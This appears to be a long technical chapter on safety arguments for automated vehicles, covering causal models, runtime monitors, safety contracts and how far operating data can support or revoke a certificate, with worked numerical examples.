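*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* shows how much evidence supports a claim by dividing confidence into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. In its example, a traffic cone detector found 2,334 of 2,440 cones (95.66%), which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. A detector that found 22 of 23 cones would have almost the same success rate, but its uncertainty would be 0.08, about a hundred times as high. The researchers then added some uncertainty to their own detector's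 result because even a large test set might not be representative.

During operation, the method examines ten camera frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones. Frames without violations raise belief slowly, while violations immediately convert some belief into disbelief. Ordinary Bayesian counting would react much less. After 2,440 test results, ten more missed cones would lower the success rate only from 95.7% to 95.3%, even if all ten were in roadworks the car was approaching.

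The stronger reaction is sensible for a warning, but the researchers chose its size, so the resulting belief is no longer a straightforward estimate of how often the detector succeeds. Engineers could use this belief to trigger a slower speed or a review of the safety case, but they could not compare it directly with a limit on accidents per hour. The monitor also needs the true number of cones, which the simulator supplies. A car on the road would need another sensor or a later check by people to get that number.

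## Automated driving: structural causal models in the safety argument

The parking network calculates the probability of safe detection, given the car's sensor readings. Before software permits an action, it must also predict the action's effects. Records of past driving, like the delivery robot's records of quiet crossings, can mislead engineers about these effects, because drivers choose their actions for reasons that also affect the risk. Several research groups have therefore proposed causal models for the safety cases of automated cars.

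### Slow cars in fog

Suppose a manufacturer has records of 1,000 drives along one road and wants to decide how fast its automated cars should go there. In this invented data, fog covered the road on 20% of the drives. Drivers went slowly on 10% of the clear drives and 90% of the foggy ones.

| Conditions | Drives | Near-miss rate | Expected near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, slow | 80 | 1% | 0.8 |
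| Clear, fast | 720 | 2% | 14.4 |
| Fog, slow | 180 | 10% | 18.0 |
| Fog, fast | 20 | 20% | 4.0 |

Slow drives had 18.8 near misses in 260 drives, or 7.2%, and fast drives had 18.4 in 740, or 2.5%. The rate was higher for slow drives because 69% of them took place in fog, compared with 3% of fast drives. Software that predicted near misses from speed alone would correctly predict a higher rate for slow cars, but if the manufacturer made its cars drive faster as a result, it would double their risk in both kinds of weather.

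An intervention breaks the link between weather and speed. Under do(slow), every car goes slowly whatever the weather, so only 20% of the slow drives are foggy. The near-miss rate is then 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.8%. Under do(fast), it is 5.6%. This calculation is an example of the adjustment formula:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

Here Y is a near miss, X is the speed and Z is the weather. The observed rates of 7.2% and 2.5% come from the same sum with P(Z = z | X = x) in place of P(Z = z). The observed rate for slow cars is therefore weighted by the weather in which people chose to drive slowly, while the adjusted rate is weighted by the weather on the road as a whole.

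This average is useful when somebody has to decide before knowing the weather, for example when approving a fixed speed for a shuttle that has no fog sensor. A car with a working fog sensor doesn't need the average. If it detects fog, it can compare the 10% for slow cars in fog with the 20% for fast ones, and ordinary conditioning gives the right answer.

Both calculations assume that fog is the only thing that influences both the drivers' speed and the near misses. They also need records of each speed in each kind of weather, and the 20% figure is based on only 20 drives. Adjusting for more variables doesn't always help. If the manufacturer also adjusted for hard braking, which is partly a result of driving fast, it would remove some of the effect it was trying to measure.

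### The parts of a structural causal model

The adjustment formula relies on a causal model to identify which variables to adjust for. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) uses the standard definition by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which a structural causal model has four parts:

- U, the exogenous variables, whose causes lie outside the model.
- V, the endogenous variables, which the model explains.
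- F, a set of functions, one for each endogenous variable, that compute its value from its causes.
- P(U), a joint probability distribution over the exogenous variables.

In the fog example, V contains fog, speed and near misses. The function for speed takes the fog and an exogenous variable that stands for everything else about the driver, such as being late for work. Once the exogenous variables have values, the functions determine every variable in V. The intervention do(slow) replaces the function for speed, which removes the arrow from fog to speed in the graph.

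A causal Bayesian network uses the same kind of graph, with a probability table for each variable instead of a function. Engineers can use it to calculate the effect of an intervention, but usually not what would have happened in one particular case. Suppose a fast car has a near miss in fog, and an investigator wants to know whether driving slowly would have prevented it. The near-miss rate is 10% at low speed and 20% at high speed. If every situation that causes a near miss at low speed also causes one at high speed, slowing down would prevent half of the fast cars' near misses. If near misses at the two speeds arise in entirely different situations, it would prevent all of them. Both cases are consistent with the rates, so the investigator can conclude only that the probability that slowing down would have prevented this near miss is between 50% and 100%. The investigator could answer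 the question with the functions of a structural causal model, but engineers need to know much more to write those functions, and the two rates are enough to decide whether to permit driving.

Either kind of model adds assumptions to the safety case. Whenever engineers leave an arrow out of the graph, they assume that one variable does not directly affect another, and reviewers can dispute that assumption like any other.

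### Image brightness and missed objects

Engineers can make the same mistake with a camera that the manufacturer could have made with speed. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the weather affects both how brightly an object is lit and how well a camera-based detector works. The rates below follow from the paper's probability tables.

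| Light on the object | Objects missed, as observed | Objects missed, by intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.20% | 5.75% |
| Medium | 5.27% | 5.10% |
| High | 4.76% | 5.85% |

With the mix of weather held constant, the detector works best on objects in medium light and worst on brightly lit ones. Its observed miss rate is nevertheless lowest for brightly lit objects, mainly because they are more common in sunshine, when the detector works better anyway. An engineer who relied on the observed rates might add software to brighten the images, which would raise the overall rate of missed objects from 5.5% to 5.66%. Software that shifts images towards medium brightness would lower it to 5.39%.

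These two designs differ by only 27 objects in 10,000, but they change the rate in opposite directions. The calculation also assumes that brightening an image in software affects the detector in the same way as more light on the object. That may be wrong, since software that brightens a dark image also amplifies its noise. Engineers would have to test the modified images before using the 5.39% figure in a safety case.

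### Comparing a causal network with a fault tree

Gansch and colleagues then compared the two methods on a larger example, a perception system with two sensors. The first sensor has trouble with small or partly hidden objects, and the second with dense traffic and distant objects. Fusion software combines their results and usually misses an object only if both sensors miss it.

The fault tree treats these four conditions as independent. In the causal network, dense traffic and small size can make an object more likely to be hidden. Conditions can also have more than two states, so an object can be largely hidden, partly hidden or fully visible. The network also replaces the fault tree's perfect AND and OR gates with slightly unreliable ones.

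Engineers use importance measures to find which causes in a fault tree matter most. Birnbaum importance is the change in the probability of the top event for a small change in the probability of one cause. Risk reduction worth divides the current failure probability by the failure probability when the cause is absent, so a value of 2 means failures are half as likely without that cause. When causes are independent, observing that a cause is absent gives the same failure probability as removing it, so engineers can interpret both measures causally.

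Hidden objects rank third of the four conditions by Birnbaum importance in the fault tree, but first in the network. Dense traffic hides objects from the first sensor and also impairs the second, so in the network the measure attributes to hidden objects some of the harm that traffic causes. The two models also differ on risk reduction worth. The value for dense traffic is infinite in the fault tree, because the tree's gates allow no failure without it, but 3.59 in the network, which allows for other failures.

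Gansch and colleagues therefore define causal versions of these measures. Let Y be a missed object, x the state of a condition and x_ref a reference state, such as "fully visible":

- Relative causal effect = P(Y | do(X = x)) / P(Y | do(X = x_ref))
- Interventional risk reduction worth = P(Y) / P(Y | do(X = x_ref))

The relative causal effect shows how harmful a condition is when it occurs. The interventional measure shows how much the system would improve if the condition were always in its reference state, so it also depends on how often the harmful states occur.

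| Harmful state | Reference state | Relative causal effect | Risk reduction worth, observed | Risk reduction worth, interventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense traffic | Light traffic | 9.64 | 4.64 | 4.64 |
| Distant object | Close object | 5.36 | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| Largely hidden object | Fully visible object | 3.95 | 2.49 | 1.97 |
| Small object | Normal-sized object | 2.66 | 1.14 | 1.14 |

The two versions of risk reduction worth differ only for hidden objects, the only condition in the table with causes in the graph. The system misses about 1.9 objects in 10,000. Among fully visible objects it misses about 0.75 in 10,000, which is 60% lower, partly because fully visible objects are more common in light traffic. If engineers could make every object visible without changing the traffic, the rate would fall to about 0.95, a reduction of 49%. A safety case that used the 60% figure would overstate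 the benefit of, say, a higher camera position.

### Pairs of conditions and separate paths

The worst combination is a largely hidden object in dense traffic, which is 32 times as likely to be missed as a fully visible object in light traffic. Gansch and colleagues explain that conditions are particularly harmful together when they affect different sensors, because a miss requires both sensors to fail. They rank pairs that affect only one sensor as relatively unimportant. Their numbers support this for small, largely hidden objects, where the ratio is 9.7, but less clearly for distant objects in dense traffic, where the ratio is 23 even though almost all of the effect comes through the second sensor.

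Their tables cast doubt on their conclusion that improving the fusion software would substantially reduce the number of missed objects. In about 98.6% of the system's misses, both sensors missed the object, so even perfect fusion would remove only the other 1.4%. A third sensor or better detectors would probably help more.

Dense traffic can cause a miss along two paths, by hiding the object from the first sensor or by impairing the second sensor directly. To separate them, the calculation sets the traffic to "dense" for one path and "light" for the other. The path through the second sensor multiplies the miss rate by 8.1, which accounts for 82% of the total increase. The path through hidden objects multiplies it by only 1.2, which accounts for 2%. The remaining 16% occurs only when both paths act together. Engineers who want the system to work in dense traffic should therefore start with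 the second sensor.

No road can have dense and light traffic at once, so no ordinary experiment can check this result directly. The result also depends on the graph being right. Gansch and colleagues state that the numbers in the perception example do not come from a real system, and they leave validation with real data for later. The study shows how to calculate the measures and how much the choice of measure can matter, but not that any real detector has these weaknesses.

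### Structural Causal World Models

Gansch and colleagues analyse how failures arise and spread, but engineers also need to turn the results into requirements. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026), by researchers at the University of York and elsewhere, proposes a method for this. It describes a model of the conditions in which a system can operate safely, including the system's surroundings and internal state. The model combines causal links and probabilities with symbolic constraints, which are rules that software can check.

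An operational design domain often lists separate limits for rain, light and speed. In a Structural Causal World Model, these attributes become variables with causal links between them. Suppose rain makes the road slippery and shortens the distance at which a car can detect a pedestrian. The symbolic constraint is then that the car must be able to stop within its detection distance.

| | Dry road | Wet road |
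|---|---|---|
| Braking | 5 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| Stopping distance at 50 km/h, with a reaction time of 1 second | 33 m | 46 m |
| Detection distance | 60 m | 35 m |
| May the car drive at 50 km/h? | Yes | No |

Engineers can work backwards from the constraint to a requirement. To drive at 50 km/h on a wet road, the car needs a detector with a range of at least 46 metres. If the range is only 35 metres, engineers can require the car to stay below about 42 km/h. Each requirement traces back to the hazard of being unable to stop for a pedestrian. Rain affects both braking and detection, which engineers could easily overlook if they set the two requirements separately.

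The causal links also show what the car can change. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance but does not change the rain or the road surface. A car usually cannot measure the grip of the road ahead, but it can estimate it from rain, temperature and wheel slip, using the same kind of updating as in the parking network. If the estimate is uncertain, engineers can require the constraint to hold with a stated probability.

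Engineers might then use software to turn the constraint into a monitor. The monitor would recalculate both distances several times per second and reject any speed at which the car could not stop in time. Zou and colleagues illustrate their method on driving examples, but only for hazard analysis and deriving requirements. They present the model as a basis for later runtime monitoring and verification of probabilistic guarantees.

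Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that the simulation, the runtime monitors and the safety case may rest on different interpretations of uncertainty and operating limits. Deriving all of them from one model would make them consistent, which is an advantage over the earlier monitors. But a cause missing from the model would then be missing from all three, so engineers would still want some tests that don't depend on the model.

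### Causal arrows and causal calculations

A network whose arrows follow causes can still be used for purely correlational calculations. Gansch and colleagues therefore sort earlier work both by whether the arrows follow causes and by whether the calculation involves an intervention. They list four studies with causal arrows but only correlational calculations, two of which Gansch co-authored.

The answer to both questions is yes for their perception example, because they calculate do(X = x) for single conditions, for pairs and along separate paths. Four of the five had also worked on *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022), which already analysed interventions that set a variable to a specific value. Pearl's method can often estimate the effect of an intervention from recorded data, without experiments, if the graph is right and the records include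 the necessary variables.

The same two questions apply to SINADRA, whose networks Fraunhofer calls "causal". Their arrows run from causes to effects, for example from a pedestrian near a crossing to braking by the car ahead. The calculation predicts braking from an observed pedestrian. It involves no intervention, because the following car does nothing to the pedestrian. This is sufficient for predicting what the other driver will do, but predicting whether a lane change by the following car would make the other driver brake requires treating the lane change as an intervention.

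A simulator can test such predictions because it can restart from the same moment and try a different action. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Counter-factual Safety in Automated Driving* does this in the MetaDrive driving simulator. From a recorded state, its benchmark tries the positions and speeds that the car's planner could have chosen and records what happens shortly after. The usual measures of a world model's quality do not directly test whether it can judge actions the car did not take. Every action in the benchmark starts from the same conditions, so fog cannot distort the comparison between speeds as it did in the driving records. The results still depend on how realistically the simulated drivers react.

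### Common causes missing from the records

Adjusting for fog gave the right answer because fog was the only common cause. Suppose instead that half of the foggy drives were also icy, and that drivers noticed the ice but the records omitted it.

| Foggy drives | Share that went slowly | Near misses when slow | Near misses when fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ice | 98% | 15% | 56% |
| Without ice | 82% | 4% | 16% |

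These numbers produce almost exactly the same records as before. In fog, 90% of drivers went slowly, with near misses on 10% of the slow drives and 20% of the fast ones. But the true near-miss rate under do(fast) in fog is 0.5 × 56% + 0.5 × 16%, or 36%. The records make fast driving look much safer than it is because almost nobody drove fast on ice. Neither a fog sensor nor more records of the same kind would fix this. Checking the predictions against ordinary driving wouldn't reveal it either, because 20% of the fast drivers in fog really did have near misses.

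Engineers could add a sensor for ice, or randomize speeds so that they no longer depend on the road surface. Random speeds in fog are acceptable in a simulator or on a closed track but not among other road users. If neither option is possible, the safety case can state how strong a hidden cause would have to be to reverse the decision. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) similarly proposes that a world model should pass on its uncertainty and any unsupported premises to the safety checks that use its predictions. In a certificate, one such premise would be that no unrecorded cause affects both speed and near misses.

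Common causes that engineers know about are easier to handle. The simulated car's driving software and emergency brake used the same brake pads, and the bow-tie could not represent this shared dependence. In a causal graph, engineers can add the condition of the brakes as a variable, with arrows to both barriers.

### Graphs that data cannot settle

Even complete records may not show which way the arrows point. In the brightness example, the light affects the detector, but Gansch and colleagues note that the correlation would look the same if the detector affected the light. Graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independences, and observational data alone cannot distinguish them.

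The direction of an arrow can reverse a decision. If the arrow in the fog example ran from slow driving to fog, the model would fit all 1,000 drives equally well. But fog would then be an effect of speed, so there would be nothing to adjust for. The model would give 7.2% for do(slow) and 2.5% for do(fast), and a decision based on it would be to drive fast. This error is easy to spot because slow cars don't cause fog. The direction is harder to choose for traffic density, because dense traffic slows cars and slow cars make traffic denser.

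Gansch and colleagues prefer to have experts draw the graph and learn only the probabilities from data, since experts' numerical estimates are prone to bias. They suggest that causal discovery software might later help check parts of the graph. Howard and Kunze (2024), in *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Vehicles to Simplify Temporal System Construction*, are more doubtful about discovery because data from road vehicles can be unsuitable for it. They recommend building the model from established knowledge of how vehicles move and how their controllers work. This knowledge is a strong basis for modelling the link between braking and speed, but physics is of little use for modelling how a driver reacts to an automated car.

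### Changing numbers of road users

A graph for one car following another has a fixed set of variables, but cars and pedestrians constantly enter and leave a real street. *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* lists this among its open problems and suggests building models from modules that engineers can add or remove. The paper also proposes extending its interventions, which set a variable to one exact value. An instruction to slow down produces a range of speeds in practice, so a realistic intervention would have to set a distribution.

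Representing time makes the models larger still, because the usual approach copies every variable for each time step. With 20 road users, three variables each and ten steps per second, a model of the next five seconds needs 3,000 variables, before counting links between road users. Comparing possible actions requires a separate copy of the future variables for each action.

Howard and Kunze address both problems. They represent each vehicle with a planner that sets goals, a controller that carries them out and a model of the vehicle's physical movement. Links between vehicles represent their interactions, and the set of vehicles can change over time. They use a variable that looks up a value from the previous time step, instead of copying the variables for every step. For example, the model calculates the present speed by adding the change due to acceleration to the previous speed. The graph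 therefore stays the same size however long the period is, and they prove that methods that work on a graph with copied variables also work on theirs.

The calculation still has to go through the time steps, so a smaller graph does not necessarily make it faster. Howard and Kunze also assume that the exogenous variables are independent of one another. Unrecorded ice that affects several cars at once would violate this assumption, unless engineers added the road surface to the model.

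Their main purpose is to analyse accidents afterwards. In their example, a red car overtakes while a green car accelerates towards it, and they collide. In the model, removing either driver's decision prevents the collision, so both decisions were necessary. An investigator can wait hours for that result, but a car about to overtake would need predictions for several possible actions within a fraction of a second, and it could only estimate the other driver's intentions.

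## How far operating data can support or revoke a certificate

A causal model needs numbers, and engineers take most of the numbers in a safety case from handbooks, tests and simulations before the system enters service. Operating data gradually show whether those numbers were right, and engineers can then strengthen a claim, reopen it or withdraw permission to operate. But the worst accidents are usually too rare for engineers to estimate their rates from these data.

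### Failure rates in a factory

Automated guided vehicles carry materials around factories, often among people. Jaradat and Punnekkat, in *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, consider a vehicle that stops detecting obstacles while it is moving. It has two laser scanners and a control system that processes their signals. Their technique compares the failure rates assumed in the fault tree with those observed in use. In outline:

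1. Calculate the probability of the hazard from the assumed rates.
2. Rank the components by how much more likely the hazard becomes if each one fails, and let engineers adjust the ranking.
3. Calculate the highest failure rate each selected component can have before the hazard exceeds its limit.
4. Record that rate in a safety contract, with references to the fault tree and to the claim that relies on the rate.
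5. Count failures during operation. If the observed rate reaches the maximum, the contract is broken, and its references lead engineers to the claim they have to reopen.

| Component | Assumed failures per hour | Highest allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Control system | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹² |
| Wiring from battery to control system | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 8.0 × 10⁻¹² |
| Each laser scanner | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |

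The scanners have a much larger margin because one can fail without causing the hazard. If the control system's contract is broken, engineers reassess the claim that its failure rate suits this factory, and then the claim that the risk of losing obstacle detection is acceptable. They might fit a more reliable component or add a second one.

However, each limit allows a single component to use up the whole safety margin while the others stay at their assumed rates. If the rates for the control system and the wiring both rose to just below their limits, neither component would break its contract, but the hazard would exceed its own limit by about a quarter. If the rates for both scanners did the same, the hazard would be about 2,000 times its limit. Engineers should therefore enter all the observed rates into the fault tree together.

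The failure rates allowed in the example are also too low to observe, though the limit for the control system seems to rest on a mistake with units. The example compares a probability of failure over a year with a limit that the safety standard sets per hour. As written, the limit allows about one control system failure in 33,000 years across a fleet of 1,000 vehicles running day and night. With matching units, it would allow about 10⁻⁷ failures per hour per vehicle, or one every 14 months in the same fleet, which engineers could count.

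Even then, chance can break a contract when a system has few operating hours. Suppose engineers assume 2 failures per million hours and allow 5. Six failures in a million hours would rightly break the contract, because the chance of that many is below 2% if the assumption is correct. But one failure in the first 100,000 hours would also break it, because the observed rate would be 10 per million, and the chance of that is 18%. Jaradat and Punnekkat's algorithm calculates confidence limits but compares only the simple average with the maximum. Early in a system's life, engineers should check the confidence limits as well as the average. They would need 460,000 hours without a failure to be 90% confident that the rate is below 5 per million. So far, the technique has been demonstrated only in this worked example and has not been tried in a factory.

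### Choosing what to monitor

Counting failures covers only parts that break. In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) instead start from the safety case and ask what could happen during operation to defeat each of its claims. The following rows come from their self-driving car example.

| Claim | What would challenge it | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
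| The object detector meets its safety requirement | It misses more pedestrians than in testing | Misses per 1,000 miles exceed the test rate by 10% |
| The test cases cover the operating conditions | Light, surfaces or colours differ | Camera images fall outside the range of the test images |
| The test vehicle represents the vehicles in use | Someone fits new sensors or processors | Notice of a modification |
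| The detector's development was sound | The software has changed | An unapproved version is running |

Some of these monitors are sensors and others are procedures, such as collecting bug reports. When a monitor triggers, people carry out an assessment and may find a rebuttal, for example that another sensor makes up for the detector's misses. If they find none, they restrict where or how fast the cars may drive, or in an extreme case ground the fleet, and write the restriction into the safety case. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy had not yet evaluated the resulting monitors in operation.

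If the detector missed 2 pedestrians per 1,000 miles in testing and the operator applied the 10% trigger to each 1,000 miles separately, an unchanged detector would set it off about a third of the time. The operator would need roughly 400 misses, or 200,000 miles, to tell a 10% increase from chance.

A car cannot report a pedestrian it did not detect, so someone also has to look for the misses. Suppose an automatic labelling program finds 10,000 pedestrians in recorded images, and the detector found 9,960 of them, or 99.6%. Reviewers then check a fifth of the images by hand and find 20 pedestrians the program overlooked, 15 of whom the detector also missed. Scaling the reviewers' counts up to all the images adds 100 pedestrians, 75 of them missed, so the corrected estimate is 9,985 of 10,100, or 98.9%. Because the correction rests on only 15 misses, the true figure could plausibly be as low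 as 98.4%. If the target were 98.5%, the corrected estimate would pass, but the engineers could not yet claim that the detector meets the target.

In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) propose training monitors to detect when a change after deployment has made a component's performance a safety risk.

### Keeping formal verification and the safety case in step

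The results of formal verification can go out of date as well. Abeywickrama and colleagues wrote a plugin for PRISM, a tool that calculates probabilities from a model of a system. In their example, the properties PRISM calculates include the probability that a nuclear inspection robot finishes its patrol without entering a forbidden zone. When an engineer changes the list of properties and saves it, the plugin runs PRISM again and regenerates the GSN argument with the new results, which avoids errors from copying them by hand.

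Engineers can also mark each claim with the estimated effort of renewing its evidence. After a system change, the planned process sorts claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and people decide which to renew first based on effort and importance to safety. Engineers could rerun a tool for claims that are easy to renew, while a human reviewer would handle the important ones.

A regenerated argument is only as accurate as the model. Suppose the model assumes that the robot strays into a forbidden zone on 1 move in 1,000, but the rate in its logs is 1 in 100. Over four moves, the probability of staying out is then 96.1% instead of 99.6%. PRISM will keep producing 99.6% until someone corrects the model, because the plugin does not yet connect operating logs to the model.

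### What accident-free driving can establish

Collisions are the most direct evidence about a road vehicle, but also the scarcest. If they occur at random with an average of m kilometres between them, the probability of driving d kilometres without one is e^(−d/m). For 95% confidence that the average is at least m, this probability has to fall to 0.05:

d = −ln(0.05) × m ≈ 3.0 × m

To show that it meets a target of 3.85 million km between collisions, the car needs to drive about 11.5 million km without a collision. A hundred test cars that each drive 100,000 km a year would take 14 months. For deaths, at the EU's indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the same calculation gives 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for a hundred cars driving nonstop.

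The test is also hard to pass. A car that just meets the target has a 5% chance of covering the required 11.5 million km without a collision, and even a car ten times as safe has only a 74% chance. After one collision, the required distance rises to about 18.3 million km.

Revoking a certificate on the basis of collisions is just as slow. Over 11.5 million km, a car that just meets the target has 3 collisions on average, and a car twice as dangerous has 6. If the regulator revoked certificates at 7 collisions, it would wrongly revoke the first car's about 3% of the time and would revoke the second car's only 39% of the time. The regulator therefore has good reason to monitor precursors such as missed pedestrians, which are far more common than collisions.

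The calculation assumes that neither the car nor its use changes. Strigini (2025) states this condition in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, and agrees that establishing acceptable safety from distance driven alone takes a long time. Software updates regularly break the condition. An operator can argue that an update is harmless and keep counting the kilometres driven before it, but the evidence then depends on that argument too.

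### The same distance in different conditions

Popov (2026), in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, objects to using a single accident rate for all conditions, since sunshine and heavy rain differ so much. Popov estimates a rate for each condition and weights it by how often the car drives in that condition. With this method, even accident-free driving may make the overall estimate worse.

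Popov's invented example has five driving conditions. The initial estimates, set far higher than any real car's, give 2.29 accidents per 1,000 miles overall. Two cars then drive 100 miles each without an accident. The first drives mostly in the safer conditions, and its overall estimate falls to 2.15. The second drives 45 of its 100 miles in the most dangerous condition, where engineers had expected it to do only a tenth of its driving. That raises its overall estimate to 3.00, even though its estimated accident rate in every condition has fallen.

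One car will never drive enough to estimate its own rates well. Popov therefore combines fleet data on each condition with the individual car's own mix of conditions. With 500 accident-free miles from a fleet of five, the second car's estimate falls to 2.57, still above its starting value. The manufacturer could restrict that car without restricting the others, or use the fleet's rates to check a new city before sending any cars there. The method relies on the listed conditions capturing what matters. If "heavy rain" covers both an empty motorway and a crowded street, the fleet's rate for it may not be accurate for either.

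### A hundredfold reduction through redundancy

Redundant design can reduce the data needed. The *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes the approach behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In its simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors (a camera, a laser scanner and a radar) detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians.

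From these results, the method estimates miss probabilities of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

To reach the same estimate by testing the whole car, BMW would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure, a hundred times as many.

The saving depends on the sensors failing independently, and in the parking example fog made the two sensors' failures dependent. If spray and low sun blinded two of BMW's sensors together in 1 encounter in 10,000, the failure probability would be about ten times the estimate, and there is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 test encounters would include such a case. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, call the assumption of independent failures unrealistic. BMW's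 framework uses this assumption only for a first analysis and includes a separate examination of dependence between the sensors. That examination also needs data, so the hundredfold saving is best treated as an upper limit.

BMW also monitors its customers' cars. In the framework's example, a round-the-clock team analyses every emergency manoeuvre in which a car brings itself to a safe state. If these manoeuvres cluster unexpectedly on one stretch of road, preset criteria require the system to shut down there at once. A pattern of near misses can therefore trigger a local shutdown long before there are enough collisions to revoke the whole model's approval.

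### What an imperfect monitor lets through

A runtime monitor does not have to wait for accidents, but it makes errors of its own. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is unsafe, and the monitor catches 99% of unsafe actions and wrongly refuses 1% of safe ones. In a million actions:

| | Refused | Permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Safe | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,980 | 989,020 | 1,000,000 |

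Only 9% of the refusals are justified, although the monitor is right 99% of the time. About 1 in 100,000 permitted actions is unsafe, a much lower rate than before. If the system improves until only 1 action in 10,000 is unsafe, only about 1% of refusals will be justified. Operators may then start to override the monitor, much as Airbus A340 crews grew used to resetting the aircraft's fuel computers.

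Working with Intel Labs, Popov modelled how these errors affect road safety. Popov estimated from recordings of German motorway traffic that a car meets a hazard about 197 times an hour. Most of the other probabilities could not be measured, so Popov varied them. False alarms had no visible effect on safety. But when Popov assumed that the safety monitor failed and the car had an accident in one in a million correctly recognised hazards, the chance of an accident within 9,100 hours was about 80%.

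Popov concludes that unreliable monitors affect safety the most. Much of this effect comes from the number of hazards the car meets, 1.8 million in 9,100 hours, which makes even a one-in-a-million failure likely to happen at least once. Overlooked hazards had a smaller effect partly because Popov assumed that they were rare, at no more than 5 in 10,000, and that few of them ended in an accident. The study is therefore better evidence of how reliable a monitor has to be than of which component engineers should improve first.

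### When the monitor and the system fail together

The table assumes the monitor catches 99% of unsafe actions, whatever caused them. Suppose instead that 100 of the 1,000 unsafe actions happen in fog that also impairs the monitor, so it catches only 20 of those but still catches 99% of the other 900. It then misses 80 + 9 = 89 unsafe actions instead of 10, and about 9 in every 100,000 permitted actions are unsafe.

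Engineers therefore cannot test the system and the monitor separately and multiply the results. Popov and Strigini, in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, show that a system with a main component and a checker is as hard to assess in this respect as one with two equal channels, and that the problems are in some ways subtler.

One of these problems appears when the controller improves. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, found that more training could make a car's controller safer by itself but the car less safe. In the fog example, suppose new training cuts the controller's unsafe actions from 900 to 100 in clear air but raises them from 100 to 120 in fog. The total falls from 1,000 to 220, but the monitor now misses 1 in clear air and 96 in fog, or 97 in all, compared with 89 before. A monitor's measured error rate applies only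 to the version of the controller it was measured with, so an update to the controller should reopen the claim about the monitor, even if the monitor has not changed.

A very simple monitor may avoid part of the difficulty. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a second channel so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may have no faults at all. Engineers estimate the probability that this channel is imperfect, instead of how often it fails. If the main system fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the monitor is imperfect, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most about 1 in 100,000. The two figures can be multiplied because whether the monitor contains a fault does not depend on which demand arrives. But the engineers' doubts about the two figures may still be linked, for example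 if one misunderstanding affected both designs. The argument could suit a short program that compares a stopping distance with a measured gap, but it does not suit a neural network or any monitor whose sensor fails in the same fog as the main system's.

### When to permit an action

Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on what happens after a refusal. Let p be the probability that the action causes harm and H the size of that harm. Let F be the expected harm of the fallback and C the cost of refusing, such as a late delivery. Permitting the action is better when

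pH < F + C, or p < (F + C) / H

Here p is the probability of harm under do(act), as in the fog example with slow cars.

For the delivery robot at the kerb, let an injury count as 1,000,000 units and a refused crossing as 5. Waiting on the pavement is harmless, so F is zero. If one unsafe crossing in ten injures someone, the monitor's results lead to these decisions.

| Monitor's result | Probability that crossing is unsafe | Expected harm | Decision |
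|---|---|---|---|
| Passes, no shared cause of failure | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | Cross |
| Passes, failures shared in fog | 9 in 100,000 | 9 | Wait |
| Refuses | 9 in 100 | 9,000 | Wait |

Waiting after a refusal is right even though 91% of refusals are false alarms. In the second row, which assumes shared failures, a pass from the monitor isn't enough to justify crossing, so the robot would never cross. Its designers would have to add a different kind of sensor or keep it indoors in fog.

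The threshold also changes during the action, so a single value would be wrong either at the kerb or in the middle of the road. If stopping in the middle of the road has an expected harm of 1,000 units, the robot should keep going unless the probability of harm exceeds about 1 in 1,000, which is 200 times the limit at the kerb.

### Who sets the values

Raising the cost of a refused crossing from 5 units to 10 would reverse the decision in the second row. The delivery company has a reason to set this cost, C, high because it bears the cost itself, while people on the street bear the risk of injury. If C were high enough, the rule would permit almost any crossing. A regulator could prevent this by setting a maximum risk that no delay can outweigh, like the simulated car's limits for each severity class, and by reviewing the value placed on an injury. The company could still choose how cautious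 to be within that maximum.

In one example from BMW's framework, other cars cut in from a congested lane, and the estimated risk exceeds the permitted level. Lowering the system's top speed would have made it available too rarely, and making the sensors react faster would have caused more false braking. The engineers instead limited how much faster the car may go than the traffic beside it, and set that limit to keep the risk within the permitted level. They chose among the safe options based on convenience, without raising the permitted risk.

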